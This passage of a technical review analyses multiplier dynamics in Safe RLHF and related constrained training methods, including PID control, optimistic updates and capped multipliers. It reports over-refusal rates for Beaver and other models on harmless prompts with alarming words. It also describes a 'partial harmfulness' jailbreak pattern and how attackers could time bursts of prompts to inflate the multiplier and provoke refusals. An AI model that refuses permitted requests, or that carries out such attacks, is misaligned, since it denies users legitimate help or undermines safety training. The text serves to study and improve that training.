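ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·V

(The paper's own symbol J already includes the limit, and its d has the opposite sign, so a limit of −3 appears there as d = 3.)

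The rule is gradient ascent on the term λV, with ln λ as the variable instead of λ. The derivative of λV with respect to ln λ is λV, which is where the extra factor of λ comes from. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without a separate max(0, ·) step. Exponentiating both sides gives

λ ← λ·exp(αλV) ≈ λ + αλ²V

where the approximation holds for small steps. So compared with the plain update, each step is λ² times as large. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier moves a quarter as fast as it would under the plain rule, and at λ = 5 it moves at least 25 times as fast while the limit is broken.

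To see what a long violation does, divide the approximate rule by λ². The reciprocal 1/λ then falls by about αV at every step, so after k steps of constant violation

λ_k ≈ λ₀ / (1 − αλ₀Vk)

Under a constant violation, the multiplier grows faster than exponentially. In this approximation, it becomes infinite after a finite number of steps, when the denominator reaches zero at k = 1/(αλ₀V).

Under the exact rule, λ grows slightly more slowly than under the approximation, but it soon explodes too. The next table uses the settings of round three, α = 0.04 and λ₀ = 1, with a constant violation of 5. A mean cost of 2, the top of the scale in the published plot, would produce this violation under the later limit of −3.

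| Step | λ, plain update | λ, Safe RLHF update | Weight on harm, λ/(1 + λ), in Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.13 | 68% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.26 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.26 | 86% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 21.9 | 96% |
| 7 | 2.4 | about 1,750 | 99.9% |

The Safe RLHF update and the plain update are hard to tell apart for the first two steps. Someone who tested the Safe RLHF update only on short or mild violations could easily conclude that the two behave the same way.

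The starting value and the step size determine how much time the defender has to respond. With the same violation of 5, the approximation diverges after 20 steps with round one's settings, 10 with round two's and 5 with round three's. Round three was therefore the most exposed to a sudden violation, although the defender also started out safest in that round. In a real run, the defender responds and V shrinks, so λ need not diverge. The scale of the round-one plot suggests that λ stayed in single digits.

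The rule lowers λ just as abruptly as it raises it. If λ has reached 21.9 and the defender then becomes safe enough that V = −5, one step takes λ to 21.9 × exp(−4.4), or about 0.27. If a new wave of attacks raises V to 5 again, the approximation gives about 18 steps before λ diverges, compared with 5 when λ starts at 1. After an overshoot, the multiplier can therefore be too low and respond slowly to the next attack. An attacker who alternates between new attacks and quiet periods could exploit this, although nobody seems to have planned the Beaver red-teaming that way.

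With small steps, none of this removes windup. The violations now add up in 1/λ instead of in λ, so returning λ to its starting value still takes the same total of negative violations. If α in the worked example were chosen to give the same peak of 3, λ would still need about 400 quiet steps to return to 1. It would fall faster at first, reaching 2 after 100 steps instead of 200, so the defender would spend less time with λ near its peak.

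### Dividing by 1 + λ

Dai and colleagues divide the combined loss by 1 + λ, so even a multiplier of 1,750 never enters the defender's update directly. Helpfulness then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and harm has weight λ/(1 + λ), which sum to one. Harm's weight is 50% at λ = 1, 83% at λ = 5 and 96% at λ = 22. If the gradients for helpfulness and harm are about equally large, these percentages are also roughly harm's share of the update.

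A spike from 5 to 22 therefore adds only 13 percentage points to harm's share, and any further rise adds at most another 4. Without the division, the combined gradient could also be more than ten times as large at λ = 22 as at λ = 1, enough to damage the model in a few steps. The division gives much less protection against a sharp drop in the multiplier. When λ drops from 21.9 to 0.27, harm's share falls from 96% to 21%, and the objective shifts from almost entirely harm to mostly helpfulness.

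The division also changes the policy that training is heading towards. Dai and colleagues include a KL term in both the reward and the cost, and after the division these add up to a constant penalty, whatever λ is. (The preprint halves each term and the conference version does not, so with the published coefficient of 0.1 the effective β is either 0.05 or 0.1.) With a constant penalty β and a fixed λ, the refusal formula from the worked example becomes

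log-odds of refusal = starting log-odds + (λc − r) / ((1 + λ)β)

With the division, the last term approaches c/β as λ grows, instead of growing without limit. For the same benign look-alike as before (reward 1, cost 0.2, β = 0.5, even starting odds), the defender now refuses 31% of the time at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 5 and 57% at λ = 22, and the rate never exceeds 60%. Without the division, the rates would be 17%, 50% and 99.9%. The division therefore makes refusals of look-alikes more common at low λ and limits them at high λ.

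The ceiling also applies to real attacks, so with these numbers the defender can never refuse a recognised attack more than 88% of the time. If the limit requires more than that, λ keeps rising with almost no effect. A smaller β raises the ceilings for both attacks and look-alikes. At β = 0.1, a look-alike whose answer has a cost just 0.5 higher than a refusal's already has a ceiling above 99%. Since costs in Safe RLHF are often several points, the ceiling alone probably did little to protect harmless requests from refusal there. The steadier updates may have mattered more, because a run of a few hundred steps need not get close to the best policy for any one λ.

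Another part of the loss discourages refusal. During the reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues also kept training the defender on the original Alpaca answers to ordinary instructions. The rest of the loss is divided by 1 + λ, which keeps it bounded, so a large multiplier can't overwhelm this term. They weighted the term 8 in round one, 2 in round two and 1 in round three, so its influence was weakest in the round with the most red-team prompts.

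### Averaging, delays and a cap in the code

Dai and colleagues estimate J with a moving average of the cost model's scores. One example of this approach is a training script by PKU-Alignment, which maintains the Safe RLHF code. The copy on Hugging Face averages cost over the last 128 answers and caps λ at 5.0. It can also postpone multiplier updates for a set number of steps at the start of training, but it sets this number to 0.

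With the cap, harm can never have more than 83% of the weight. The script needs a bound like this because its multiplier step size is 0.1, two and a half times the highest published value. At a constant violation of 5, λ would rise from 1 to 1.6 on the first step, to 3.8 on the second, and past the cap on the third.

These are the settings of one baseline script, and the three Beaver runs may have differed. The paper's list of settings includes neither a cap nor a delay. The axis for λ in the round-one plot runs up to 6, so λ may have gone above 5 in that run, but an axis can extend past its data.

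Averaging smooths out noise between batches without reducing a violation's total effect on the multiplier. The script processes 16 prompts per device at a time, so 128 answers are eight successive batches from one device or a single batch pooled across eight. With one device, each batch counts in eight successive averages at an eighth of its weight, so the violation still counts in full but the multiplier responds later. The multiplier can also keep rising for several steps after the attack has stopped working, because the average still contains old costs. Seven extra steps make little difference under the plain update, but under the settings of round three λ can pass 6 in five steps.

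Delaying the first updates to λ gives the defender and the other networks time to settle before λ responds to early costs, but it can't help with an attack that arrives later in the run.

### The cost model became less accurate

The multiplier responds to the cost model's scores, not to actual harm, so errors in those scores can have the same effect as changing the limit. The sign of the score agreed with the human safety label on 95.62% of test answers in round one, 84.54% in round two and 85.88% in round three. For a single cost model trained on data from all three rounds, agreement was 85.83%. Ranking accuracy hardly changed across the three rounds, at 74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17%. Dai and colleagues report these figures but do not explain why agreement fell after round one.

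Red-teaming probably contributed to the drop in accuracy, which coincides with the first red-team prompts. But accuracy must have fallen on other prompts too, unless the test sets contained many more red-team prompts than the training data. Red-team prompts made up 9.5% of prompts in round two. If the test set had the same mix and accuracy on all other prompts had stayed at 95.62%, overall accuracy would have been 86.6% even if the cost model had been wrong about every answer to a red-team prompt. The reported accuracy was lower, at 84.54%. Under the same assumptions, the cost model would have had to be wrong about nearly 90% of those answers to explain the accuracy reported in round three.

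More likely, the answers had become harder to judge. In round one they came from Alpaca-7B, which often complied with harmful requests. Later answers came from models that had learned to avoid obvious harm. Dai and colleagues describe a class of successful attacks they call partial harmfulness, where the model refuses and gives harmful information in the same answer. Beaver-v1, for example, said it could not name an ideal murder weapon and then discussed knives and guns. Because such an answer contains the wording of a refusal, a cost model might easily give it a negative cost, which would classify it as safe.

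The later figures are even harder to interpret because the share of unsafe answers in the data fell from 51% to 30% and then to 11%. On a test set with the round-three mix, a classifier that called every answer safe would score about 89%, better than the cost model. The team may well have tested on a more even mix, but the paper does not report the mix in each round's test set. The team also began penalising large cost scores in round two, which may also have affected the figures.

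Errors in the cost model can push the multiplier λ up or down. If the model scores safe answers as harmful, J is too high, λ rises and the defender refuses more than it should. Pandit and colleagues' examples of harmless answers with positive costs suggest errors of this kind. If the model misses partly harmful answers, J is too low and λ falls while harm continues. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two cases, so separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers, measured on the newest attacks, would be far more useful to someone setting the limit.

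### How often the Beaver models refuse harmless requests

Safe RLHF's evaluation prompts came from harm categories, safety datasets and red-teaming, so its results don't measure refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They gave a Beaver model harmless questions containing alarming words, like "How can I kill a Python process?". They used the safe prompts from *XSTest* (2023), a widely used test of over-refusal, and 300 prompts of their own, called OKTest. Each model answered with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. The figures are refusal rates and include partial refusals.

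| Model | XSTest, safety prompt | XSTest, no prompt | OKTest, safety prompt | OKTest, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 18.4% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8% | 4.0% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.4% | 38.0% | 45.7% | 22.3% |
| Average of eight models | 37.2% | 20.5% | 29.6% | 14.7% |

Beaver refused far less than Llama 2 and about as much as Vicuna, another chat model descended from Meta's LLaMA family, so constrained training with a multiplier evidently does not have to produce heavy over-refusal. Changing only the system prompt raised Beaver's refusals on XSTest from 6.8% to 18.4%. A developer comparing refusal rates before and after a multiplier spike should therefore keep the system prompt fixed.

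These numbers probably describe the version before red-teaming. Shi and colleagues do not say which Beaver they tested, but their paper appeared in January 2024, and the public files for PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v2.0* appear to date from about April. If they tested Beaver-v1, its training had a limit of 0, a multiplier step size of 0.01 and the largest weight on ordinary instructions. The later versions had a stricter limit and faster updates, and they trained on successful attacks. All three changes could increase refusals, so 6.8% is not a reliable estimate for Safe RLHF as a whole. Shi and colleagues also did not test Alpaca-7B, the starting model, so their results do not show how much of Beaver's refusal rate came from the training.

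### Later experience with the method

Some of the same researchers extended the method to models that process images as well as text, and had trouble with stability. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training as "highly unstable". When performance stalled, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the cause was the preference data, the training settings or constrained optimisation itself. They added what they call a budget bound to make the optimisation more stable, and report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The instability can't be attributed with confidence to the multiplier, because images also made the safety labels less consistent, but it does show that the method's success with text did not carry over automatically.

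Their change to the safety scale may affect over-refusal as much as the bound does. Annotators scored answers from −3 to 3, with negative scores for harmful ones. A bare refusal got 0 or 1, while an answer with clear warnings and responsible advice got 2 or 3. The original Safe RLHF labels could mark both a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer as safe, although the harmlessness ranking might still separate them. If a cost model learns the newer scale accurately, it assigns a careful answer a lower cost than a refusal, so raising λ favours the answer. Ji and colleagues developed the scale for answers to risky prompts, and it would help with harmless prompts that resemble risky ones only if the cost model also scored ordinary helpful answers as at least as safe as refusals.

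## PID control: damping the multiplier

Engineers dealt with windup and overshoot long before machine learning researchers did, and they most often use a PID controller, which computes its output from the current error (the proportional term, P), the sum of past errors (the integral term, I) and how fast the error is changing (the derivative term, D). The plain dual update uses only the sum. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms to the multiplier update, and most later work on damping builds on their rule.

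### Why the plain update overshoots

Their analysis extends one that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let x be the defender's weights, f(x) the loss that training minimises (here, minus the helpfulness objective R) and g(x) the violation. If training is treated as continuous motion, with a dot for a rate of change, the weights move at velocity

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

and the plain dual update becomes λ̇ = αg. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

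ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

A weight on a spring in a thick liquid obeys an equation of the same form. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the defender towards the limit more strongly the larger the violation. Aẋ acts as friction, and the damping matrix A comes from the curvature of the loss and of the violation. When friction is weak, little slows the defender as it reaches the limit, so it overshoots. λ peaks as the defender reaches the limit, which is why the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter cycle.

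Platt and Barr proved that the system settles at a solution if A is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction. For a neural network, A is not guaranteed to be positive definite. The step size α appears only in the spring term, so changing it does not add friction.

Proportional control does. It changes the multiplier's equation to λ̇ = αg + βġ, where β is the strength of the new term (and has nothing to do with the KL penalty). If the violation changes only because the weights change, then ġ = ∇gᵀẋ, and the equation of motion becomes

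ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0

The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ adds friction to any motion that raises or lowers the cost and none to motion that leaves the cost unchanged. It is positive semi-definite, so it never removes friction. The simplest case has one weight x, measured from its value at the limit, with constant friction a and a violation of sx. Then x overshoots when a + βs² < 2s√α, the textbook condition for a damped oscillator, so a large enough β always prevents overshoot.

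The derivative term weakens both the friction and the spring, and adds a force that depends on how the cost curves along the path of training. Stooke and colleagues say this lets the controller act predictively but may make it unstable.

### The PID rule

In discrete training steps, with V for the violation J − d, the rule is

I ← max(0, I + V)

D = max(0, J − J_previous)

λ = max(0, K_P·V + K_I·I + K_D·D)

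The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain dual update with step size K_I.

The proportional term is positive only while the cost J exceeds the limit d, and turns negative once J falls below it. The derivative term raises λ when J is rising, even if J is still under the limit, and is zero when J is falling. Both terms are zero once J has settled at d, so the integral term must supply all of λ there. If the limit requires a positive λ, a controller without an integral term would settle with J above d.

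Without the max in the first line, a long period with no violations would drive I far below zero, and later violations would have to bring it back to zero before the integral term could raise the multiplier.

### The robot experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The main comparisons covered four tasks, with cost limits of 25, 50, 50 and 200 per episode.

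On one Doggo task, with K_I = 0.01, cost oscillated under the plain update at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation. On a harder Doggo task, with a limit of 50, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. Usable values of K_I therefore spanned about three orders of magnitude. The paper also compares settings by the sum of all violations over a run. PI control (proportional and integral, no derivative) lowered this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. Each point averages only four runs, and the paper reports these results as curves without exact figures.

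The derivative term removed overshoot that remained under both the plain update and PI control. In two other tests, the team raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, and the derivative term made cost climb more gradually towards the new limit. These tests most resemble an external shock, but they loosened the limit, and a new attack is more like a sudden tightening.

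Good gains also depend on the scale of the scores. When the team multiplied all rewards by 10, training behaved as if the gains had been divided by 10. They fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Runs whose reward scales differed by a factor of 100 then looked nearly identical. Without this rescaling, someone who retrains the reward and cost models between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did, would have to retune the gains each time.

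### The attack wave under PI control

In the worked example, λ starts at 1, a new attack holds the violation at 0.4 for 50 steps, and the violation falls to −0.05 once the defender has learned to refuse the attack. With K_P = 5 and K_I = 0.02, the proportional term immediately adds 5 × 0.4 = 2, so λ jumps to about 3.0. The integral adds another 0.4 over the 50 steps, which brings λ to 3.4. When the defender learns to refuse the attack, the proportional term changes from +2 to −0.25 and λ drops to about 1.15. The only windup left is the 0.4 in the integral.

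The table also includes a plain update with a step size of 0.02, equal to the PI controller's integral gain. The last row is the number of refusals beyond the usual 17% until λ returns to 1, assuming one benign look-alike per step and the same refusal formula and settings as before.

| | Plain, α = 0.1 | Plain, α = 0.02 | PI, K_P = 5, K_I = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ at first step of the wave | 1.04 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
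| λ at step 50 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| λ just after the patch | 3.00 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| λ after 200 quiet steps | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Extra refusals of look-alikes | about 30 | about 5 | about 9 |

PI control prevents about 70% of the extra refusals that the faster plain update causes, but the slow plain update does better still. PI control and the slow plain update both leave 0.4 of windup, because windup depends only on the integral gain. The proportional term provides an early response, which doesn't help in this example because J stays at 0.5 regardless of λ. Eight of the nine extra refusals under PI control happen during the wave, compared with about three under the faster plain update.

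The early response helps when the defender can already recognise the attack and its share of the prompts suddenly grows. In the example, a jump in λ from 1 to 3 nearly doubles the refusal rate on such attacks, while a slow plain update would help little for many steps. PI control is useful because it combines a quick response with a small integral gain.

The drop to 1.15 makes the PI controller look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that J stays at 0.05. In the earlier variant of the example, where J rises back towards the limit as λ falls, the controller's λ settles near 1.36 after the patch and then declines very slowly. The plain update with α = 0.1 takes about 690 steps to reach 1.36, but after about 840 steps its λ is lower than the PI controller's. The difference hardly matters by then, because at 1.36 the defender refuses 19% of look-alikes, only 2 percentage points more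 than at rest.

Repeated waves still push λ higher. If each new wave starts after 200 quiet steps and J returns to 0.05 in between, λ peaks at 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, compared with 3, 4 and 5 under the plain update.

### The price is sensitivity to noise

A proportional term also reacts to sampling error in the cost estimate. With 64 answers scored 0 or 1, the standard error of J is about 0.027 when J is 0.05. A gain of 5 turns that into random movements in λ of about 0.14 at every step, compared with 0.003 for the plain update. During the wave, when J is 0.5, they reach about 0.31.

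The derivative term is noisier because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. The standard error of the difference is about 0.038 in the quiet period. An attack that raised J from 0.1 to 0.5 over 20 steps would add only 0.02 per step, which the noise would hide. Because the rule discards decreases, the errors do not cancel, and they push λ up on average even when the true value of J is constant.

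Stooke and colleagues smoothed both signals with moving averages, keeping 95% of the old value at each step for the proportional term and 90% for the derivative. They also compared the current cost with the cost 15 updates earlier instead of one update earlier. Keeping 95% reduces the noise about sixfold, but the proportional term then takes about 14 steps to reach half its full strength. It takes just as long to fall by half after the patch, so the clean drop in the table becomes gradual.

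### Why proportional control works

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, studied a version that smooths only the proportional signal. Without smoothing, it changes the multiplier at each step by

K_I·V_t + K_P·(V_t − V_{t−1})

In this form, the controller raises λ faster than the plain update when the violation is growing and more slowly when it is shrinking. If the violation shrinks fast enough, λ falls while the limit is still broken. With gains of 5 and 0.02, this happens when the violation falls by more than 0.4% from one step to the next. Momentum, a standard aid in training neural networks, does harm here. In this formula, ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to a negative K_P, so it increases λ most strongly when the violation is already shrinking.

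One of their experiments closely parallels over-refusal. They trained an image classifier that could use at most 30% of the connections in each layer. A network that uses far fewer connections than the limit allows loses accuracy, just as a defender far below its cost limit loses helpfulness. The plain update overshot by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer. PI control kept every layer between 1.7 points below the target and 0.1 above it, and accuracy on test images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%.

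In a separate test on fairness constraints, the unsmoothed controller was unstable because the proportional term amplified noise. With heavy smoothing, which kept 99% of the old value, the controller was stable and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the plain update. The final violation was about 1.7% for both.

Sohrabi and colleagues also examined dual restarts, an earlier remedy that resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint is strictly satisfied. After an attack wave, a restart would remove all the windup at once. But once the defender has settled, J is close to d, so sampling error would make the constraint look strictly satisfied about half the time, and each reset would remove the defender's protection. They advise against restarts when constraint estimates are noisy.

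Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connected PI control to the augmented Lagrangian, a much older technique that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. The effective weight on harm becomes λ + cV, where c is the strength of the penalty and cV is a proportional term. For constraints that require an exact value, the two methods produce identical sequences of model weights when K_P equals c and the starting points match. For an upper limit such as J ≤ d, the sequences differ, but the methods can settle at the same solutions. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien used this connection to prove that, near a solution, a large enough proportional gain removes oscillation entirely. Too large a gain makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow training, and nobody knows the right value without knowing the solution.

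The equivalence requires one gradient step per multiplier update, but PPO usually takes several on each batch, and Stooke and colleagues took eight passes through theirs. After the first step, the model trains against a frozen multiplier, so the guarantee no longer holds. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in such cases.

*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026), a more recent theoretical paper, uses all three terms for exact constraints but only the proportional and integral terms for upper limits. Its proofs therefore don't cover the derivative term for a cost limit. Its protection against windup stops the integral from drifting below zero while the limit is comfortably met, much like the max in Stooke and colleagues' rule. It doesn't prevent the integral from building up during an attack, so it doesn't shorten the recovery after a long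 violation.

### Less favourable tests

Other groups have found smaller benefits. *Saute RL* (2022), which promotes a rival method, compared PID control with a plain Lagrangian method on simulated tasks and reports no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On one task, driving a car to goals, average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several interacting constraints, only a narrow range of gains, around K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly steady near their limits. A developer with separate limits for violence, fraud and privacy might have the same problem.

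The largest comparison is *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). On each task, Spoor and colleagues trained models with 25 fixed multipliers, ten times each, and compared the best fixed value with the plain update and PI control. The first version covered four navigation tasks, and a later one added four locomotion tasks, for 2,480 runs in all. The best fixed value differed widely between tasks. In the first version, the plain update matched it on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which they attribute to the different path training takes when λ changes. This makes it more plausible that adjustment itself helped Safe RLHF beat the fixed weights Dai and colleagues tried.

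PI control smoothed the multiplier but did not consistently improve performance. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", because the outcome depends on the gains. In the later version, the best method varied by task, and even by cost limit within the same task.

This is weaker evidence against PI control than it appears. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, thousands of times larger, although the two teams may have scaled costs differently. At a K_P of 0.0001, a violation of 100 cost points adds only 0.01 to λ. The integral gain was also 350 times smaller than the step size of the plain update, so the two methods differed in more than the proportional term. The result does show that an off-the-shelf setting can't be relied on.

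### Optimistic updates for language models

Li and colleagues ran the direct test on a language model. Their optimistic primal-dual method makes each update twice. It first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the latest available values. It then goes back and makes the actual updates, using the predicted multiplier to train the policy and the predicted policy to measure cost. The predictions counteract the tendency of the policy and multiplier to circle the solution.

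Li and colleagues prove that the distance to the solution, measured as the KL divergence between policies plus the squared error in λ, shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The guarantee covers the last step, not just the average over training. It assumes exact optimisation over all possible policies, a reference model that gives every answer some probability, and a fixed distribution of prompts. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update.

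They illustrated the method on a problem with one prompt and two answers, where the policy could give the more rewarding answer at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the plain method kept oscillating and the optimistic one converged. They then trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They used ordinary PPO for the policy and applied the prediction through the multiplier. The plain method ended with worse safety, while the optimistic method met the limit and scored higher on reward.

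Li and colleagues chose aggressive step sizes to destabilise the plain method. Their multiplier step size of 0.5 is more than 12 times the largest that Dai and colleagues published. The results therefore show that optimism tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it improves on a well-tuned plain update. They also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, and did not measure refusals of harmless prompts.

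In this experiment, Li and colleagues update the logarithm of λ, replacing the current violation V_t with 2V_t − V_{t−1}, which equals V_t + (V_t − V_{t−1}). This is PI control with equal gains, as Sohrabi and colleagues had already noted for optimistic updates in general. Equal gains barely reduce windup from an attack. In the worked example, with both gains at 0.1 and the rule applied to λ itself, λ would climb to 3.04 and drop only to 2.99 after the patch.

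*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) presents a related method. It combines an extragradient step, which makes a trial update and then uses the gradient at that point for the actual update, with penalties that keep both sides close to their recent values. The method is designed for harder problems than a single cost limit, and the paper's language-model experiment tests a different algorithm, projected gradient descent-ascent.

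### When an attacker drives the cost

All these methods damp oscillations that the defender and the multiplier produce between them. The derivation of the friction term shows what changes when someone else can move the cost. It assumed that the violation changes only through the defender's weights. If an attacker also changes the prompts, then ġ = ∇gᵀẋ + ∂g/∂t, where the last term is the change that would occur even if the defender stood still. Leaving aside the way new prompts alter the gradients, the equation of motion becomes

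ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = −β(∂g/∂t)∇g

The friction term is still there, so proportional control still damps the defender's own overshoot. But β now also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, where it turns the attacker's changes directly into pressure on the defender to lower J. In the worked example, a single batch of attacks that raises J by 0.1 raises λ by 0.5 under PI control and by 0.01 under the plain update. An attacker who wanted the defender to refuse harmless requests would find short bursts much more effective against the PI controller than against the plain update, although little of the effect would last.

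The argument about windup still holds against an adaptive attacker, because it is only arithmetic. With a small integral gain, the integral term grows little during a violation, whatever its cause, and the proportional term disappears when the violation ends. The convergence theorems are harder to apply, because they describe the approach to one fixed solution and each new attack moves that solution. They could still apply between waves of attacks if the quiet periods are long enough.

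Sohrabi and colleagues point out that a controller needs the cost to fall when the multiplier rises. This more basic assumption can fail during the wave itself. If the attack is well disguised, as in the worked example, raising the multiplier doesn't reduce the cost, and a larger proportional gain mostly adds refusals of harmless requests that resemble the attack. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates outside influences and compensates for them, seems a more natural fit for an outside attacker. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 74% fewer safety violations with ADRC in reinforcement learning tasks. But ADRC also has to act through the multiplier, so it would have the same problem.

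Stooke and colleagues measured success partly by counting violations during training, because a real robot can break things while it learns. A language model's training answers normally reach no users, so a violation halfway through a run does no direct harm. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should worry about such violations at all, or simply choose the best model that training produced. Damping matters to a defender mainly because, without it, any saved model might come from the long recovery after a wave, when λ is still high for no current reason.

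Damping does not change the refusal floor, because the integral term still has to bring λ to the same resting value as the plain update.

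## Capped, squashed and fixed multipliers

PID control and optimistic updates change how the multiplier moves. A developer can instead limit its range, either by capping it or by passing it through a bounded function, which is called squashing. A third option is to choose the multiplier before training and keep it fixed. All three methods prevent the multiplier from growing without bound, but they also make the defender less able to respond when attackers change their prompts.

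### Limits set where a score stops being useful

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) contains an early example of squashing. The paper first appeared in October 2023, the same month as Safe RLHF, and is about over-optimisation, where a model trained too hard against a reward model gets higher scores but gives worse answers. The team trained GPT-2, a small model by 2023 standards, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One scorer measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human ratings.

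To set the limits, they trained models on one scorer at a time and recorded the scorer's level at which the evaluation score peaked, which they called the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the combined data because the two scorers were correlated. Its best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks and worked better as limits. In the constrained runs, they then minimized the KL divergence from the original GPT-2 while requiring each score to reach its proxy point.

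This method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even when the fixed weights were tuned with as many preliminary runs as the proxy points. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Lowering the limits by 10% made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality, while raising them by 10% let training push the scores past the point where they were useful. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits during a single run, guided by occasional evaluations. This worked well, though they caution that the range of workable limits was small enough for the search to start near a good answer.

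A developer could choose a cost limit d in a similar way, by lowering it in steps until human ratings fall or refusals of benign look-alikes rise too far. But a new attack changes J even when the defender stays the same, so a limit found on one mix of prompts may be too strict or too loose for the next. The method's best runs required scores to equal their proxy points exactly, which allowed negative multipliers. A developer shouldn't copy this version for harm, because a negative multiplier would reward the defender for harmful answers whenever J was below d.

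The quality a score is meant to measure can also change while the score stays at its limit. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method with larger models as a baseline. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models imitated it. The constraint kept the imitation model's score near the limit, but the gold score kept changing. In ordinary PPO runs, the imitation model agreed with the gold model on about 76% of comparisons when the answers resembled its training data, but on only 58% when they didn't. A cost model could become unreliable in the same way when it faces new kinds of attack.

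### Why squashed multipliers stick

Moskovitz and colleagues squashed their multipliers because noise made the updates unstable. For a constraint that requires a score to reach at least a set limit, they used the logistic function σ, which maps the stored multiplier μ to a weight between 0 and 1. With one constraint, the constrained score gets weight σ(μ) and the main objective gets 1 − σ(μ). This bounds the size of each update but not the ratio of the two weights, which is e^μ. With μ = ln λ, the weights are the same as those Safe RLHF gets by dividing by 1 + λ.

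For exact constraints they used tanh, which gives weights between −1 and 1. They used very little momentum because it made the squashed multipliers "sticky", meaning that the multipliers stayed high too long after the constraint was met. Dai, Chen and colleagues also found that the multiplier came down too slowly with tanh, in runs that had few steps because each batch was large. They replaced tanh with clipping to the range from −1 to 1.

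The likely cause is that tanh is almost flat near its ends. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(ξ), where ξ is the stored multiplier. At a weight of 0.5 the slope is 0.75, but at 0.99 it is only 0.02, so a large change in ξ barely changes the weight. Suppose ξ starts at 0, rises by 0.1 per step during a 50-step violation, then falls by 0.1 per step once the constraint is met. When the violation ends, ξ is 5 and the weight is 0.9999. The weight then takes 45 steps to fall to 0.5. A clipped multiplier would reach 1 after ten steps, stay there, and fall to 0.5 five steps after the violation ended.

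Some implementations would differentiate through tanh and so also multiply each update by its slope. This stops ξ at about 1.8 instead of 5, but ξ also falls more slowly, and the weight still takes about 46 steps to reach 0.5. Both versions are examples of windup, in which the output is bounded but the stored sum takes a long time to unwind. Clipping the stored value itself prevents this.

### What a cap does to the solution

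Let Λ be the cap. For a given policy, the multiplier that makes the Lagrangian smallest is Λ if the limit is broken and 0 if J is below it. The best policy under a capped multiplier is therefore the one that maximises

R(π) − Λ·max(0, J(π) − d)

If Λ is at least λ*, the multiplier at the solution of the original problem, the cap leaves that solution unchanged and only limits how far the multiplier can overshoot. The penalty Λ·max(0, J − d) is never less than λ*(J − d), so no policy can score higher under the cap than in the Lagrangian at λ*, where the constrained solution π* is already the best.

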